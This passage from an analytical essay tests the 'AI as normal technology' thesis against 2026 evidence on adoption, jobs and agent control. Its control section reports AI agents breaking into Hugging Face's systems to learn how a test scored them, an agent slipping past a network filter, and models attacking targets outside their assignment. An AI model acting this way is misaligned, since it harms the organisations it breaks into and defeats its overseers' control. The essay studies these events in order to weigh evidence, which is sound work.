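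Whether AI's adoption looks unusually fast also depends on which earlier technology it is compared with. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% in three years. The essay replies that computers were expensive and people used them for more hours, so AI may have spread more slowly once hours of use are counted. oliviahelens thinks AI is closer to social media, search and the smartphone, which took off in years, than to the personal computer. The surveys also miss use by businesses whose own software calls on a model. Lee Vinsel, by contrast, finds adoption over the same period entirely normal.

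A year and a half is too short to confirm a prediction about decades. The larger problem is that both camps expected the mid-2020s to look ordinary. Suppose the normal technology view implied a 95% chance of low unemployment in 2026 and the rival view implied 90%. If unemployment turns out to be low, someone who started with 50% confidence in the normal technology view should move only to about 51%.

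Mass unemployment would have changed the same person's confidence much more. If it had a 5% chance under the normal view and a 50% chance under the rival view, their confidence in the normal view would have dropped to about 9%. (The two cases use separate invented numbers.) For now, then, economic news could lower confidence in the thesis more than it could raise it. Thompson observes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, an occupation that recently seemed vulnerable, so the thesis has avoided an early refutation.

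The prediction about high-stakes work is narrower, so it should be testable sooner, but the essay excludes military AI from it. oliviahelens notes that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes. This would otherwise be strong evidence against slow adoption in dangerous settings. Testing the claim as written requires evidence from places such as hospitals and courts, where surveys disagree about what professionals use AI for.

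### Keeping AI agents under control

The most dramatic evidence of 2026 concerns control of AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated independently and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how the test scored them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

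OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. In September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a later version in November.

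Anthropic and OpenAI responded too, promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September six technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Supporters of the thesis can point to much here that fits it. Companies made ordinary security mistakes, discovered them and stopped work until they had better safeguards. The essay predicts that badly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense, and OpenAI did hold back a product for that reason. The pauses were also not drastic by the standard Narayanan and Kapoor set out in their reply to Thompson, because the burden fell on the companies responsible for a demonstrated harm. The joint article had also warned that AI would remain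 misaligned in ways that tests often miss, so both camps expected some failures.

The essay relies heavily on monitoring, which is supposed to let people intervene in real time. Critics can point out that the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. They can add that the September incident happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

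The July attack is also some evidence against a less noticed prediction in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents that learn to chase a single score over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, circled forever to collect points instead of finishing the race. The agents in July were also pursuing a test score, and they were effective enough to break into a company.

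The prediction is about what control requires, so none of this settles it. A break-in shows that OpenAI failed to keep control of its agents, but not that keeping control required a technical breakthrough. Giving the agents less access might have been enough. To refute the prediction, someone would have to show that agents got out even though a developer had competently used the best ordinary methods. Each new failure after a round of improvements makes it more plausible that ordinary methods are not enough, but does not prove it.

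Repeated tests are more informative than incidents, which depend partly on luck. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in a simulated setting with some of its safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model carried out an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that rate keeps rising as models improve, control will depend increasingly on barriers outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor always wanted most of the defence to come from such barriers, so they would not regard the trend as a refutation, but the barriers would have to be much more reliable than they were in July.

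### Indicators agreed in advance

Most of these arguments began after the evidence had arrived, when each side could choose the interpretation it preferred. The remedy is to name the evidence in advance, and a reader commenting on the joint article asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Both sides had already promised to keep working together on measures that would distinguish early between the two futures they describe. The guide also mentions that the Golden Gate Institute for AI is trying to find indicators that both camps accept.

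Good indicators are difficult to write because the more precise one is, the more likely it is to measure something few people care about. Forecasting sites need questions with clear answers, so they tend to define milestones by narrow skills. The essay cites a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that passing these exams would not even show whether AI can replace professional workers. But if a question tried to capture everything important about a lawyer's work, people would disagree about the answer.

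Their own proposal is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on benchmarks. In September 2025 they planned to turn it into an early warning system that would show researchers when agents had become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They describe this as measuring the present rather than predicting the future. They think better measurement is urgent because the two camps disagree about facts already available, such as the speed of adoption.

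A capability threshold would help with testing because Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive claims are about what happens after AI becomes capable. While agents remain unreliable, that is an obvious explanation for slow adoption, and Alexander can say that better models will remove the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that crossing the thresholds is necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and that it will test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely.

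Suppose HAL showed that agents could reliably handle insurance claims. The thesis would pass a serious test if insurers still gave most claims to people ten years later, and fail it if they handed nearly all of them to AI within a year. But before agents crossed that threshold, the two camps would have to agree on the occupation, the required reliability and the number of years. Otherwise supporters could blame regulation if adoption was slow, and explain fast adoption by saying that insurance had turned out to have few barriers.
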